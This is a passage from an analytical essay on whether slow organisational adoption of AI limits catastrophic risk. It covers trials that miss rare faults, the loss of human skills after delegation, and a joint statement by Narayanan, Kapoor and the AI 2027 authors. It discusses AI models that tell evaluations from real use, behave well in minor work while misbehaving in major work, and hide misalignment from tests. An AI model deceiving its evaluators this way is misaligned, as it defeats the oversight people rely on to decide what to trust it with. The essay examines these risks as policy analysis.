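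Not every organization insists on such a trial, as the early spread of Epic's sepsis model showed. When there is a trial, it removes some faults much better than others. Suppose that of 1,000 AI systems, 800 are sound, 150 are plainly faulty, and 50 behave well in minor work but not in major work. If a trial catches 140 of the plainly faulty systems and none of the 50, then 860 systems pass. The share of bad systems falls from 20 to 7 percent, but the share that fail only in major work rises slightly, from 5 to 5.8 percent, and people will trust those systems more because of their clean records.

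A system can be among the 50 without deceiving anyone. It may never have been used in the conditions that trigger its fault, such as an ice storm during a cyberattack. Christiano's correlated failure starts with conditions of this kind, and years of scheduling maintenance crews would not reproduce them.

Deception makes the difficulty worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only in situations where misbehavior would be survivable, but they need it to behave well in situations where misbehavior would be catastrophic. They can't test those directly, because a failed test would allow no second attempt. As systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test, which is another reason to worry about a closure that ends with the newest model.

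Carlsmith thinks trials can be useful. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. Developers can observe an AI in far more situations than anyone could observe a person, and can repeat an experiment while changing one detail at a time. Its record in safe situations is therefore evidence of how it would behave in dangerous ones, as long as it isn't choosing its behavior to mislead them. His argument is also about systems that could cause a catastrophe by themselves. An AI in one utility's control room leaves some room for mistakes, unless most other utilities depend on the same model.

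Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for it, and advances in AI improve detection as well as deception. Defenders can inspect a system's internal workings, and safeguards outside the system would limit the damage from anything they miss. This is a reasonable research program, but calling deception an engineering problem doesn't show when engineers will solve it. The safety of delegation would also depend on progress during the delay, which the delay alone doesn't guarantee.

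According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in use, though this doesn't show that models conceal harmful aims, because a model could just be more careful when it recognizes a test. Minor work has an advantage over formal tests here, since it is real use. To behave well in minor work and misbehave later, a model would have to tell minor work from major work. This may be easy, because a system that controls transmission lines has different tools and data from one that schedules repairs.

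### Taking functions back

If trials can miss a serious fault, it matters whether people can take a function back from AI once they discover the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way left to regain their influence. A legal right to switch a system off doesn't give them one if nobody can do the system's work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a utility's skilled operators leave each year, and that the utility stops replacing them once it delegates their work to AI. Suppose also that the remaining operators could train enough newcomers to double their number every three years.

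| Years since delegation | Skilled operators left | Time needed to restore full staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | About 2 years |
| 10 | 35% | About 5 years |
| 20 | 12% | About 9 years |

In the meantime, the utility would have to keep running a system it no longer trusted, go back to an earlier version that might share the fault, or supply less power. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the remaining operators are as good as they ever were. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI had kept their jobs, so under effective delegation the number of staff may be a poor guide to whether they could take over.

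Reversal is also harder for a whole society than for one organization. A single utility can borrow operators from its neighbors, but not if they all discover the same fault in the same week. Alexander's point of no return includes a political version of this problem, in which AI controls so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course.

A delay clearly helps preserve human skills while it lasts. If people still run the grid in 2050, they will still know how. Once AI takes over, those skills will survive only if somebody pays for practice that seems unnecessary on an ordinary day, and a firm that pays for it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

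### What both sides agree on

The supposed opponents of this objection accept much of it, as a joint statement of November 2025 shows. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and soon far surpassing people. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

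Both groups expect industries to hand tasks to AI slowly until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as top humans. Both think that in 2029 AI may still be unfit for settings that demand high assurance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal. The dispute is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive and whether it would shorten the delay in adoption, more than about how fast organizations adopt today's AI. In late 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

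The statement's heading is "AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems." The text beneath it is narrower and concerns only current AI and autonomous control. Its examples are data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team allows that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once someone has rigorously shown the systems to be aligned or adequately controlled, but adds that nobody is close to that level of assurance.

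Both groups also agree that AI will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations don't detect, and that people should not give any system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. This is a significant concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because if evaluations often miss misalignment, success in minor work isn't enough reason to hand over major work, and something else has to keep the system from getting that much power.

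*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, recommends that governments delay superintelligence. In its scenario, which is not meant as a prediction, the United States and China act to push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the added years are for solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the changes reversible.

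In the scenario, governments hold back the most capable systems while use spreads so quickly that only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. This is nearly the opposite of the delay the objection predicts, in which capability advances while use lags behind. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting who may have powerful AI, because they think this concentrates power and weakens society's defenses. They would rather regulate use.

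Despite these differences, both groups think policy is needed to secure restraint in critical systems. If they are right, the objection becomes a conditional forecast that delegation will be slow if governments keep the rules that slow it. That forecast can't justify dropping the rules, because a legislature that relaxed them on the assumption that adoption is naturally slow would remove part of the reason to expect slow adoption.

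The effect of such a rule would also depend on its wording. A ban on autonomous control by "current" AI has no obvious end, and if a government lifted it under commercial pressure, the newest models would enter use all at once. A rule that specified the evidence required for each version would instead produce a version lag. The joint statement doesn't specify this evidence, and the two groups would probably disagree about it.

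### Which bottlenecks to remove

Kapoor and Narayanan want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI adoption. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a nonprofit research organization. Kapoor and colleagues still expect organizations to change slowly. They call institutions an important source of stability, but say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

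They criticize people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to adapt to them. They write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself. Their examples of misplaced resistance are opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, they ask whether simulation could replace some clinical trial testing and whether regulators could work differently.

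This is consistent with their original essay, which also warned that the benefits of AI wouldn't arrive without help from policymakers. But it weakens the objection's forecast of decades of delay, since two of the people most associated with the objection now want to shorten some of the lags.

The effect of reforms that speed adoption on risk depends on which delays they shorten. A ban on AI legal advice prevents its use, so replacing the ban with supervised trials would let courts and clients learn from modest systems before much more capable ones arrived. Shortening a clinical trial, which tests one product, is safe only if simulation reveals the same harms sooner. For a control room, a simulator would have to reproduce the rare storm that an operator might otherwise wait 20 years to see.
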